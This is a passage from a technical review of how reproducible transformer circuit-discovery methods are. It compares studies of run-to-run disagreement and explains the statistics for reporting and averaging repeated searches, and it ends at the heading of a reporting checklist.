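Researchers also make many decisions unrelated to sampling. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six ways ablation experiments often differ and showed on three published circuits that faithfulness is highly sensitive to such details. In a preprint published in August 2026, Mahale used their software for a much larger comparison, to find out whether two competent analysts would describe the same model the same way in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires.

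Mahale searched GPT-2 small for IOI circuits using every combination of reasonable choices of search objective, ablation method, corrupted prompt type, evaluation metric, size threshold, prompt format and seed. One of the seven objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each yielded a circuit and a short claim about whether the behaviour is mainly in early, middle or late layers and how many components it involves.

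The median pairwise Jaccard index was 4%. Much of this low overlap comes from differences in size, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. In about 47% of pairs, the larger circuit had at least 25 times as many edges as the smaller, so the index could not have exceeded 4% even if one circuit contained the other. Some of the claims differed only on size, but the two most common conflicted on location. One was that the behaviour is in early layers with many components (41.1%), and the other was that it is in late layers with few (28.5%).

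Mahale then held one setting fixed at a time, comparing only circuits that had the same value for it:

| Setting held fixed | Pairs with different claims | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | – |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% | 13.8 |
| Ablation method | 70.1% | 3.0 |
| Search objective | 70.2% | 3.0 |
| Size threshold | 70.7% | 2.5 |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% | 2.2 |
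| Prompt format | 72.3% | 0.8 |
| Seed | 73.1% | 0.09 |

The evaluation metric matters about 150 times as much as the seed on this measure. Standardising any one setting still leaves the disagreement far from zero. Holding circuit size fixed lowers it more, to 27.5%, but size is a result of the search, so an analyst can't standardise it without changing the search's stopping rule.

The 0.09 points do not mean that changing the seed changes the claim in 0.09% of cases. Suppose there are only two possible claims, the other settings favour each equally often, and each new seed has a 10% chance of producing the claim that a run's settings do not favour. Two runs that differ only in their seed would then disagree 18% of the time. But half of all pairs with different settings would disagree whether or not they shared a seed, so fixing the seed would appear to have no effect. Measuring the seed's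 own effect requires comparing runs that match in every other setting.

The claims are also too coarse to reflect most changes in the edges. Two circuits with no edges in common produce the same claim if both are small and lie mainly in late layers. Mahale's result therefore supports only the conclusion that, when analysts differ in all these ways at once, using the same seed barely helps them agree on a general description.

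Mahale takes the kappa of 0.015 between the circuits' answers as evidence that they also work differently. Kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every fixed size. But a third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and accuracy at the bottom of the size range was about 51%, no better than guessing between the two names. Unrelated guesses have a kappa of zero whatever produced them. At the top of the size range, accuracy was about 95%, and errors that rare make kappa unreliable. The low kappa does rule out the idea that the search kept finding interchangeable versions of one working circuit, though mostly because so many of the circuits didn't work.

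The four metrics are also unevenly represented in the pool. The rule for choosing a circuit's size excluded 78% of combinations under one metric and 0.3% under another, so a single metric accounts for 52% of the remaining circuits instead of a quarter. Giving the four metrics equal weight might change both the 4% and the 73.2%.

Mahale is the preprint's only author, and the study covers one model and one task. A smaller replication on Pythia-160M is planned but had not been run when the preprint appeared. The seed in this study only selects which prompts the search uses, so its small effect doesn't show how much seeds matter in DiscoGP or Edge Pruning, where they also control the mask noise.

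## Deciding what disagreement between runs means

Low overlap between two circuits has at least three possible explanations. The search may be noisy, so more prompts or a better-trained mask would increase the overlap. The model may contain several circuits that each do the task, so even a perfect search could return different ones. Or the model may have one mechanism larger than either circuit, with each run capturing a different part of it.

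An edge is a connection between components of the model. A mechanism is the procedure those components carry out, meaning the intermediate facts the model computes and how it uses them. Two circuits can send the same information along different edges, so circuits with different edges may still implement the same mechanism.

The three explanations lead to different expectations when the researcher scales up the search:

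| Change | Noisy search | Several working circuits | Parts of one mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| More prompts | Overlap rises towards 1 | Overlap levels off below 1 | Overlap rises if some parts matter more than others, and otherwise levels off |
| Longer training | Overlap rises | Runs settle on different circuits | Runs still differ while circuits are small |
| Larger circuits | Overlap falls as weaker edges enter | Overlap rises once a circuit has room for several routes | Overlap and faithfulness rise together |

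Training length is hard to test because the edges a learned mask keeps can become fixed early in the search. Slowing the whole schedule, or averaging the gradient over several masks per step, would be a fairer test than adding steps at the end.

When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in IOI prompts, the average overlap between EAP circuits fell as they kept more edges. A noisy ranking of edges would produce this pattern. But those circuits did poorly on IOI, so the result may not apply to circuits that work.

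### The case for several working circuits

The clearest evidence comes from networks small enough to search completely. In an earlier 2025 paper, Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on Boolean functions (rules that map true/false inputs to a true/false output) and enumerated the possible explanations. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues' summary, they found several circuits with zero error, several interpretations of what a single circuit computes, and several algorithms that fit the same network. The numbers grew sharply with network size. Because the search was exhaustive, search noise cannot account for these multiple explanations. However, a Boolean function of a few inputs has only a few cases to get right, so it is a weaker constraint than a language task with thousands of possible prompts.

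Chen and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small by making DiscoGP avoid circuits it had already found. If $R$ is the set of edges in an earlier circuit, $E$ the set of all edges and $l_e$ the trainable number behind each edge's mask, they add the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

to the training loss, with a weight $\lambda_o$. The usual sparsity penalty is the same sum over all edges, with weight $\lambda_s$. An edge from the earlier circuit therefore costs $\lambda_s + \lambda_o$ to keep, while any other edge costs $\lambda_s$. The search can still reuse an edge if the task needs it badly enough.

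This produced two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name on every prompt. They shared 96 of the 2,351 distinct edges across the two circuits, for a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, for an index of 0.019, so the overlap is low but twice the chance level. Across the other tasks, pairs found in this way had Jaccard indices between 0.05 and 0.11 and accuracies from 91% to 100%.

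The 0.041 is not typical of the method. In a separate series of 20 penalised IOI searches, the first two circuits had an index of 0.13, compared with 0.185 for two ordinary runs that differed only in their initialization. Across the whole series, the penalty reduced the number of edges common to every circuit from 20 to 11, while mean accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.95% to 99.6%.

The 0.041 pair overlapped much more in their components, with an index of 0.64. But each circuit used about 70% of the model's components, and two random selections of that size would have an index of 0.54. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the two circuits work the same way.

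### What perfect accuracy leaves open

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has several IOI mechanisms, all active when the model runs normally. This claim is much stronger than the accuracy figures support.

Suppose a model has ten edges that each add 1 to the score of the right name, and nothing else affects the choice between two names. Any one of these edges is then a perfectly accurate circuit, because accuracy only requires the right name to score higher than the wrong one. A search could return ten circuits with no overlap, although the model has a single mechanism that adds up ten equal contributions. If the researcher instead required 90% of the full model's logit difference, every circuit would need at least nine of the ten edges, and any two circuits would have an index of at least 0.8.

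A second problem is that the model performs poorly when one circuit of the pair (A) is switched off. Its accuracy is only 46.2%, even though 1,193 of the 1,289 edges in the other circuit (B) remain. If A and B were independent copies running side by side, B would still do the task. Either some of the 96 shared edges are vital to both circuits, or B works only when the rest of the model is off. Neither explanation fits two complete mechanisms in normal use. DiscoGP also trains each circuit so that its removal breaks the task, which favours edges that other routes depend on.

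The 20 penalised circuits do seem to share some vital edges. Chen and colleagues intersected the circuits' edges, discarded any that were not on a path from input to output, and ran the remaining 11 under zero ablation. Accuracy was still above 90%. The average circuit in this series had 929 edges, so nearly 99% of them were needed only for the last few points of accuracy.

### The three-edge circuit

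Chen and colleagues searched every smaller combination of those 11 edges and found a three-edge circuit with 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the input embedding to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of attention head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output.

This circuit can hardly work the way the full model does. An attention head's query and key inputs determine which positions it reads, and its value input determines what it copies from them. In this circuit the query and key receive nothing, so the head reads all earlier positions equally, whatever the words are. It can detect at most how often each name occurs. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the score of names it reads. An IOI prompt contains the subject twice and the indirect object once, so equal reading would lower the subject's score more and leave the indirect object, which is the right answer, with the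 higher score. In the full model, the head mostly reads the indirect object and so lowers the right answer's score.

That account of the three edges is inferred from the wiring, but it is easy to test by running the circuit on Wang and colleagues' prompts that repeat both names. GPT-2 small usually still chose the right name on these prompts, but a circuit that only counts names should do no better than guessing.

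The three edges nevertheless matter a great deal to the circuits that contain them. Removing them from the penalised IOI circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues excluded the edges from the start, DiscoGP found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. The circuits therefore seem to share a common core, contrary to the many-circuits view.

One of their two replies is that no single edge of the three is essential. Removing any one from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowers it to about 31%. But this is true of the full model, whereas in the three-edge circuit the edges form a chain, so removing any one leaves no path to the output. The result is also strange if the full model relies on that chain, because removing one edge should then do as much damage as removing all three. In the full model, these edges must also affect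 the answer through other routes.

The other reply is that DiscoGP can find circuits without the core if IOI is split by the order of the names. The answer is then always the first name in one half ("Mary and John ... John gave a drink to") and always the second in the other. With the three edges banned, Chen and colleagues found what they describe as highly functional circuits for each half, with under 3.5% of the edges. But after this split, a circuit for the first half can output the first name without working out which name repeats. Running each circuit on the other half would expose this shortcut, since a circuit that relies on position would choose the wrong name nearly every time.

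### The counting argument

Chen and colleagues also give a proof that different circuits with the same behaviour should exist. They treat a circuit's output as a subset sum, in which each edge contributes a fixed amount to the output on each prompt and the output depends on the total for the edges the circuit keeps.

Let $D$ be the number of outputs recorded, counting all prompts, and let no edge contribute more than $B$ to any of them. Divide the range of each output into intervals of width $\delta$. For circuits of $s$ edges, the number of possible combinations of intervals is at most

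$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}.$$

There are $\binom{|E|}{s}$ circuits of that size. If that exceeds $K$, at least two circuits must fall in the same combination, so their outputs differ by no more than $\delta$ anywhere. To guarantee that two such circuits also have a Jaccard index of at most $\tau$, the proof needs

$$\frac{\binom{|E|}{s}}{K} > 1 + V_\tau,$$

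where $V_\tau$ is an upper bound on how many circuits overlap with a given one by more than $\tau$. Finally, if the full model prefers its answer by a margin of at least $\gamma$, and a circuit's logits are all within $\gamma/2$ of the full model's, the circuit gives the same answer.

The proof ignores layer normalisation and assumes that edge contributions add linearly. Ablation usually breaks this assumption, because removing an early edge changes what later components receive. A larger problem is that the counting step shows only that two circuits resemble each other, and both could be unfaithful to the full model in the same way. To conclude that the circuits are faithful, Chen and colleagues also assume that the circuits' outputs are close to the full model's, which is a large part of what the proof was meant to establish.

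They do not check whether GPT-2 meets the counting condition, which is hard to meet. For circuits of 987 edges in the usual graph, with an overlap limit of 0.041 and a single output per prompt sorted into only ten intervals, the condition holds for at most about 13 prompts. Low-overlap circuits may still exist for larger test sets, as the experiments suggest, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

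### The case for one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Bayat Makou and colleagues, examines the opposite possibility, that circuits with different edges can compute the same thing. The researchers used a copying task in which the model sees five random words, followed by a target word and ten distractors. It then sees the same five words again and has to produce the target. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the model's training data, and added a control group drawn from all four. They ran ACDC three times per group, with new words each time, on five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

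The table compares circuits from the same band with circuits from different bands. It also shows how accurate a circuit for rarer words is on more common words, and vice versa.

| Model | Index within a band | Index between bands | Rare-word circuit on common words | Common-word circuit on rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
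| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

Two circuits for the same band already differ a great deal, and changing the band adds very little difference. Circuits also transfer well between bands, at least in models above 70 million parameters (the smallest model is bad at the task itself). The main exception is the 71.7% for Pythia-1.4B. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since rare-word circuits keep more edges. Results on a second task, subject-verb agreement, support this explanation, because rare-word circuits were not consistently larger there and transfer was better in the other direction in four of the five models.

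They then separated the edges found in all five groups from those found in only one. The edges found in all five recovered from 71.4% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model to 13.7% in the largest. The edges found in only one group did nothing alone, but adding them to the common edges raised accuracy substantially. The gain on other groups' words was 81% of the gain on their own group's words in Pythia-70M and 97% in Pythia-1.4B. The same number of random edges gave only 1–3%.

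This is good evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words. The unshared edges are also more than clutter, because they contribute far more than random ones. Yet only 1–2% of them appeared in all three runs for their own group. Most likely, the copying mechanism needs more than the universal edges, and many different sets of extra edges can supply the rest. Edges shared by most groups, though not necessarily all, recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model with more than 70 million parameters.

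The two papers disagree less about the data than their titles suggest. Both find many sets of edges that perform the same task, and a small group of edges that contributes disproportionately to performance. Chen and colleagues count each set as a different mechanism, while Bayat Makou and colleagues count them as versions of one mechanism.

### Does equal output mean equal mechanism?

Good transfer between circuits cannot settle that question by itself. For example, suppose two programs check whether a list of whole numbers has an even sum. One adds the numbers and checks whether the last digit of the total is even. The other counts the odd entries and checks whether that count is even. The programs agree on every list, and transfer between lists would be perfect, even though their intermediate steps differ.

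Telling such programs apart requires looking at their intermediate steps. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with interchange interventions, replacing an internal activation on one prompt with the corresponding activation from another and checking whether the output changed as expected. They report that activations are interchangeable between frequency bands, which supports the claim that Pythia handles rare and common words alike. This is less direct evidence about two circuits from the same band, because comparing them would require swapping activations between the circuits.

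They also checked that their tests can detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. In six models where direct ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, the tests detected both the structural and the functional difference. The null result on copying is still limited, because the transfer test could reliably detect a home advantage only if it was at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, and the circuits don't distinguish between positions in the text or between features within a component.

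*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of evidence. It builds circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a layer's activations into many directions, few of which are active at once. An edge joins two features in successive autoencoder layers if they are active together and point in similar directions. The method keeps edges that are more common on prompts showing a behaviour than on contrasting prompts. It then averages the feature directions in each layer into a steering vector, which researchers add to the model's activations to suppress the behaviour.

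Repeating the procedure with two random draws of prompts on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, gave two circuits for toxic text with an edge Jaccard index of 0.765. Their steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.898. For sycophancy (agreeing with whatever view the user expresses), the figures were 0.579 and 0.969. The effect on behaviour was also nearly the same in both draws.

Averaging alone produces some of this agreement. If the unshared features pointed in unrelated directions, the cosine would roughly equal the fraction of features the circuits share. Based on the published feature overlap, that fraction is about 0.93 for toxicity and 0.77 for sycophancy. The shared features are therefore enough to explain the toxicity result, but the sycophancy result suggests that different features substituted for one another.

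The paper compares only one pair of draws per behaviour, and other comparisons in it look less stable. When what appear to be the same two draws were compared with the original circuit, the average edge index was only 0.429 for toxicity and 0.224 for sycophancy, and the cosines were 0.827 and 0.767. Replacing only the contrasting sycophancy prompts with others of the same kind lowered the cosine to 0.446 and the reduction in sycophancy from 0.070 to 0.014. Agreement between the vectors shows only that two circuits are equally good for steering, because adding a vector to the model can change its behaviour whether or not the model normally uses those features to produce it.

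### Checks on a pair of circuits

When two runs find different circuits, a practitioner can narrow down the explanation by testing those circuits, without a new search. The tests should keep only the selected edges and measure logit difference as well as accuracy. Repeating them under a second kind of ablation is also worthwhile.

1. Swap the circuits across data. Run A on the prompts that produced B and vice versa, then run both on each sentence template separately. A circuit that fails on one template may rely on a shortcut such as name position. If one circuit is much larger, trim it to the size of the other first, or size alone may explain why it transfers better.
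2. Compare outputs prompt by prompt. Plot A's logit difference against B's, and each against the full model's. Two circuits with perfect accuracy can still favour the right name strongly on different prompts. Cohen's kappa is less useful here, for the reasons that made it hard to interpret for Mahale's circuits.
3. Ablate the shared and unshared edges separately, using the table below. For each set, remove the same number of random edges as a control.
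4. Compare activations. For components in both circuits, check whether their outputs when the circuit runs alone resemble their outputs in the full model. The head in the three-edge circuit would probably fail this test. Then swap activations between A and B at those components.
5. Train a mask to choose the wrong name. GPT-2 small almost never does so on IOI. If the search finds an equally small circuit that reliably does, then a circuit's accuracy is poor evidence that the full model uses it.

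| Test | Noisy search | Several working circuits | Parts of one mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only the shared edges | About as faithful as A or B | Much less faithful | Less faithful |
| Remove A's unshared edges from the full model | Little change | Little change, because B still works | Performance drops |
| Remove both sets of unshared edges | Little change | Performance drops sharply | Performance drops further |
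| Run A and B together | Little gain | Little gain | More faithful than either |

Real models may give mixed results. In Pythia-1.4B, the universal edges did little alone, which fits either of the last two columns. But the unshared edges did nothing without the universal ones, so the unshared edges were not complete circuits. Backup heads can also hide the effect of a removal. A small drop after removing one set of edges is therefore ambiguous until the researcher has removed the other set as well.

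## Reporting and averaging repeated runs

A reader needs results from both runs to find out why they disagree, but some of the best-known papers on circuit discovery report no repeated runs.

| Paper | Repeated runs | What changed between them | What the paper reports | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, Cao and colleagues | Not stated | – | One score per task and setting | Main text and appendix |
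| ACDC, Conmy and colleagues | Not stated | – | Results over a range of thresholds and penalties | Main text and appendix |
| Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues | 12 per task | Starting mask | Sparsity, KL divergence and pairwise Jaccard index | Short summary in the main text, results in an appendix |
| DiscoGP, Chen and colleagues | 20 per task | Starting mask | Mean and lowest accuracy, mutual overlap | Comparison of pairwise overlap with chance in an appendix |
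| EAP-IG, Méloux and colleagues | 100 bootstrap datasets per model and task | Prompts | Mean and variation of circuit error and pairwise Jaccard index | Averages in the main text, details in an appendix |
| EAP and related methods, Mahale | Five seeds for each combination of settings | Prompts | Mean and quantiles of pairwise overlap, with a 95% interval for the mean | Main text |

Cao and colleagues report their scores to two decimal places with no measure of spread. For dependency parsing in the reset BERT model, their subnetworks beat a small classifier trained on the model's activations by only 0.22 points, and readers can't tell whether another seed would reverse that order. On the trained model the gap was 10.2 points, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

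Conmy and colleagues tried many settings but report no repeated runs at any of them. This matters little for ACDC, which has no random noise. Subnetwork probing does have random noise, and they ran it at 32 penalty strengths on one task, so each of those 32 results depends partly on chance.

The three papers from 2026 report much more, but all of them set out to study instability or the existence of several circuits. They don't show that researchers mainly interested in a task now routinely repeat their searches.

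### Averaging scores, curves and edges

Scores are easiest to average when the circuits are the same size. If five runs each return an 800-edge circuit, their mean KL divergence estimates the average for further 800-edge runs. Averaging over different sizes is misleading, because faithfulness rarely improves linearly as a circuit grows. Suppose the KL divergence is 120 divided by the number of edges. A 400-edge circuit then scores 0.30 and an 800-edge circuit scores 0.15. Their mean score is 0.225, but a circuit of their mean size, 600 edges, would score 0.20.

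Researchers can also average curves of faithfulness against circuit size. They choose the sizes in advance and average the runs' scores at each one. This takes little compute with EAP-IG, because one set of edge scores yields a circuit of any size. ACDC needs a new search for each threshold, and the resulting sizes vary from run to run, so the researcher has to interpolate along each run's curve before averaging. With Edge Pruning, the user can adjust the final cutoff to get an exact size. Each curve counts as one observation, however many sizes it covers, because it comes from one sample of prompts.

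Researchers can also average edge scores before applying the cutoff. For an attribution method, averaging the scores from several datasets of equal size gives exactly the scores of the pooled dataset, so it is equivalent to using more prompts. If the method ranks edges by absolute value, the averaging has to come before taking absolute values, so that positive and negative scores for an edge with no real effect tend to cancel. Otherwise, such an edge would have an average score of about 0.8 standard deviations (for normally distributed noise), however many datasets the researcher adds.

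Averaging masks across runs makes their values harder to interpret, because two interchangeable edges can both average 0.5 even though each mask gives them only values of 0 or 1.

Averaging finished circuits does not produce another circuit. A list of selection frequencies can't be run as a circuit, and the mean faithfulness of 12 circuits doesn't measure the faithfulness of their union or intersection. Méloux and colleagues use a "median circuit" to compare their settings, and in each comparison it is identical to at least one of the circuits the search returned. A researcher who needs a single circuit for a diagram could similarly choose the run with the highest average overlap with the others, and should then explain that choice in the caption.

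Averages over tasks and models should be reported with a breakdown by task and model. Méloux and colleagues report a mean bootstrap index of 0.561 in their main text, but it averages over eight combinations of model and task whose values range from 0.33 to 1.00.

### Spread between runs and uncertainty in the mean

Suppose five runs of a search return circuits of equal size with KL divergences of 0.20, 0.22, 0.21, 0.29 and 0.23. The mean is 0.23. The differences from the mean are −0.03, −0.01, −0.02, 0.06 and 0, and their squares add up to 0.0050. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of runs) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.035.

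The standard deviation measures how much results vary between runs. Adding runs makes the estimate more accurate but doesn't systematically lower it, because the search is just as variable.

The standard error of the mean estimates how far the mean of five runs typically lies from the mean of infinitely many. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here $0.035/\sqrt{5} = 0.016$. Twenty runs with the same standard deviation would have a standard error of 0.008.

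A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range:

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}} = 0.23 \pm 2.78 \times 0.016,$$

or about 0.19 to 0.27. The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t distribution and depends on the number of runs. Many people use 1.96 out of habit, but this is right only for large samples. With five runs, an interval based on 1.96 would contain the true mean about 88% of the time instead of 95%.

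The interval for the mean is narrower than the range a future run should fall in, although it is often mistaken for that range. The wider range includes the variation of a single run as well as the uncertainty in the mean. Its half-width is $t\,s\sqrt{1+1/N}$, so a sixth run should score between about 0.12 and 0.34. Someone who plans to run the search only once needs this wider range.

All of these calculations assume that scores are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful for a KL divergence close to zero. In the example, the run at 0.29 accounts for 72% of the total squared deviation. With so few runs, it is best to report all five values.

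An author could write this result as 0.23 ± 0.035, 0.23 ± 0.016 or 0.23 ± 0.044, so the ± sign always needs a label. In their comparison of run times, Bhaskar and colleagues give the sparsity of all three methods as 96.6 ± 0.1 without defining the 0.1. It is probably a tolerance for matching circuit sizes, since it is the same for every method. They report no spread for the KL divergences beside it.

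### Choosing the best run

Reporting only the best of several runs makes a method look better than it is. If KL divergence is normally distributed across runs with a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.035, the lowest value is on average 0.189 among five runs, 0.165 among 20, and 0.142 among 100. Someone who runs the method once should still expect 0.23.

Noisier methods gain more from this. Suppose a method has a worse mean of 0.25 but a standard deviation of 0.07. Its best score over 20 runs would average about 0.12, much better than the 0.165 above.

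The chosen circuit's score is also biased if the researcher used the same prompts to choose it and to score it. Part of the variation between runs is real, since some circuits are more faithful than others. The rest comes from scoring on a limited number of prompts, which happen to suit some circuits better than others. Suppose the real part has a standard deviation of 0.030 and the scoring noise has one of 0.018, independent between circuits. The combined standard deviation is then 0.035. The best of five runs would again score about 0.189 on average, but the same circuit would score about 0.200 on new prompts, and the difference of 0.011 is due to scoring noise.

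Using separate data solves this second problem. The researcher finds the circuits on one set of prompts, picks the best on a validation set, and scores only that one on a test set. The test score is a fair estimate of the chosen circuit's performance, but not of what a single run would achieve, so a paper should also report the number of runs and their average score.

Bhaskar and colleagues split their prompts in this way and note that earlier work had usually tested circuits on the prompts used to find them. They also saved and evaluated the mask every 64 steps, about 46 versions over a run of 3,000 steps, but always reported the final one. Reporting the best version would have been another, less obvious best-of-$n$ choice. Cao and colleagues list only a training set and one other set for each task, which leaves no separate data for choosing a setting.

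The same bias affects settings researchers choose after seeing the results. On one task, Conmy and colleagues reversed ACDC's usual order for testing attention heads because that gave better results. They disclose the change, but the published scores are for the better of two arbitrary orders.

Selecting the best runs also affects plots that show a Pareto frontier, the set of circuits for which no other circuit is both smaller and more faithful. Each point on the frontier is the most faithful circuit found among those of about its size or smaller. With a random method, trying more settings improves the frontier even if no setting is better than the others. It would be fairer to fix the settings, run each one several times and plot the average curve.

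### More seeds or more datasets

If the prompts and the mask noise both affect the result, the number of runs alone doesn't determine how precise the mean is. Suppose a researcher draws $D$ separate samples of prompts and runs the search on each with $S$ new seeds. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{data}}$ be the variance between samples of prompts, once seed effects have averaged out, and $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ the variance between seeds on the same sample. The variance of the overall mean is

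$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{data}}}{D} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{D\,S}.$$

More seeds shrink only the second term. With a standard deviation of 0.030 between datasets and 0.035 between seeds, the formula gives these standard errors:

| Datasets | Seeds per dataset | Total runs | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.031 |
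| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.010 |

Averaging over a thousand seeds on one dataset is barely better than averaging over 20, and much worse than averaging 20 runs that each use a different dataset. The 12 runs per task that Bhaskar and colleagues report differ only in the seed, so their spread measures the effect of mask noise on one sample of prompts but not how much results vary between samples.

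Running one seed per dataset is the most efficient way to estimate the mean, but it can't separate the two kinds of variance. With five datasets and four seeds each, the average variance within datasets estimates $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$. The variance of the five dataset means estimates $\sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \sigma^2_{\text{seed}}/4$, so subtracting a quarter of the first estimate gives an estimate of $\sigma^2_{\text{data}}$. A confidence interval should use the five dataset means as its observations, because treating all 20 runs as independent would make it too narrow.

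Bootstrap datasets do not count towards $D$. If a researcher has 200 prompts and resamples them 100 times, every bootstrap dataset is drawn from the same 200 prompts. The spread over the 100 results estimates how much a new sample would change the circuit. But the mean over the 100 results still depends on the original sample, so dividing the spread by $\sqrt{100}$ would understate the mean's uncertainty.

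### Why 66 pairs are not 66 observations

Twelve runs make 66 pairs, and each run belongs to 11 of them, so one bad search lowers 11 values of the Jaccard index.

Suppose 11 circuits have an index of 0.6 with one another, and the twelfth has an index of 0.3 with each of them. The mean over all pairs is 0.55. Treating the 66 values as independent gives a standard error of 0.014. A more realistic method is the jackknife, which removes one run at a time and recalculates the mean from the remaining pairs. If $\bar{J}_{(i)}$ is the mean without run $i$ and $\bar{J}_{(\cdot)}$ the average of these values, the standard error is

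$$\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar{J}_{(i)}-\bar{J}_{(\cdot)}\right)^2}.$$

Here the mean is 0.600 if the outlying run is left out and 0.545 if any one of the others is left out. This gives a standard error of 0.05, more than three times the naive estimate.

The naive standard error can be too small by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{N-1}$ for $N$ runs, so the problem gets worse with more runs. For IOI in the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, Méloux and colleagues found a mean index of 0.39 over 100 bootstrap datasets, with a variance of 0.107 (a standard deviation of 0.33). Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of pairs, 4,950, would give a naive standard error of 0.005, but the correct value could be as high as 0.046.

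A bootstrap can provide an interval if it resamples runs instead of pairs. For 12 runs, the researcher draws 12 at random with replacement, calculates the mean index over the pairs they form, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of these means is the interval. Because a draw can include the same run twice, the calculation should leave out pairs that match a run with itself. Such pairs have an index of 1 and make up one pair in 12 on average, so including them would raise the mean in the example from 0.55 to about 0.59.

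Mahale resampled 7,561 combinations of settings in this way 10,000 times and reports a mean index of 0.140, with a 95% interval of 0.138 to 0.142. With so many combinations, self-pairs are too rare to matter. They dominated the results in some smaller comparisons, with groups of two to five combinations, and Mahale dropped the intervals there. For three runs, reporting the three pairwise values is better than calculating an interval.

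### The proposed threshold of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues suggest a mean pairwise Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets as a "reasonable minimum bar" for calling a circuit stable. They suggest that researchers whose circuits fall short add a caveat about reliability. They call the number tentative and say that a principled threshold needs wider discussion.

The threshold is high enough that only one of their own eight combinations of model and task passed it. That was subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the circuit had one edge. The other seven had means between 0.33 and 0.69.

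A hundred runs also take a long time with some methods. The times below come from Bhaskar and colleagues, and the totals are calculated from them. The first three rows are for 200 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small on one H100 processor.

| Search | One run | 20 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 21 seconds | 7 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 15 hours | 3.2 days |
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 4.3 days | 22 days |
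| Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, using 32 processors | about 35 hours | 29 days | 146 days |

The last figure is 112,000 processor-hours, while Bhaskar and colleagues estimate that their whole project took about 5,000. Using a coarser graph can make repeated runs faster. Conmy and colleagues finished one ACDC search for IOI in eight minutes by giving each attention head a single input instead of three, so 100 repeats would take about 13 hours. The result would apply only to the coarser graph.

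Fewer than 100 runs can be enough to detect a clear failure. GPT-2 small had a mean index of 0.67 on IOI, with a standard deviation of about 0.125 over pairs. With 20 runs, the standard error would be at most about 0.04, and the 95% interval would be no wider than about 0.59 to 0.75, which is entirely below the 0.8 threshold. A researcher with a slow method could start with 20 runs and add more only if the interval includes the threshold.

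The guideline doesn't specify the number of prompts, which matters more than the number of bootstrap datasets. More bootstrap datasets only make the estimate of the overlap more precise, while more prompts tend to raise the overlap itself. The same method could fail with 100 prompts and pass with 10,000. The circuit would really be more stable with 10,000, but "stable" would mean little to a reader who didn't know the number of prompts.

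For a learned-mask method, the researcher must also decide whether to change the seed along with the data. Edge Pruning's overlap between seeds is 0.5 to 0.7, which is below 0.8 even before resampling the data. Keeping the seed fixed might produce a higher index, but it would leave out a source of variation that anyone repeating the search will face. It is better to change both for the main result and report the effect of the seed separately.

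Circuit size affects how easily runs reach the 0.8 threshold. In a very small circuit, swapping a single edge lowers the index below 0.8. A one-edge circuit can still pass if the search nearly always picks the same edge. If it chooses between two edges, the mean index exceeds 0.8 once it picks one of them in more than about 89% of runs. Random circuits that each contain 89% of the model's edges would also reach 0.8. The threshold should therefore be reported with the chance level, and a fixed threshold is most useful for comparing circuits of similar size.

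A circuit can also be stable but unfaithful to the full model. When Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets for subject-verb agreement, circuits in the base Llama model had a mean overlap index of 0.80, yet their answers differed from the full model's on 77% of prompts. The coefficient of variation of circuit error, which they also recommend, doesn't reveal this problem either. It was 0.02 for these circuits and 0.23 for GPT-2 small, whose circuit's answers differed from the full model's on only 6% of prompts. The coefficient is calculated by dividing by the mean error, so a large error makes a bad circuit look consistent. A threshold for overlap should therefore apply only to circuits that meet a stated level of faithfulness.

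### A minimum checklist

A paper that presents a circuit as a finding about a model should report at least the following:

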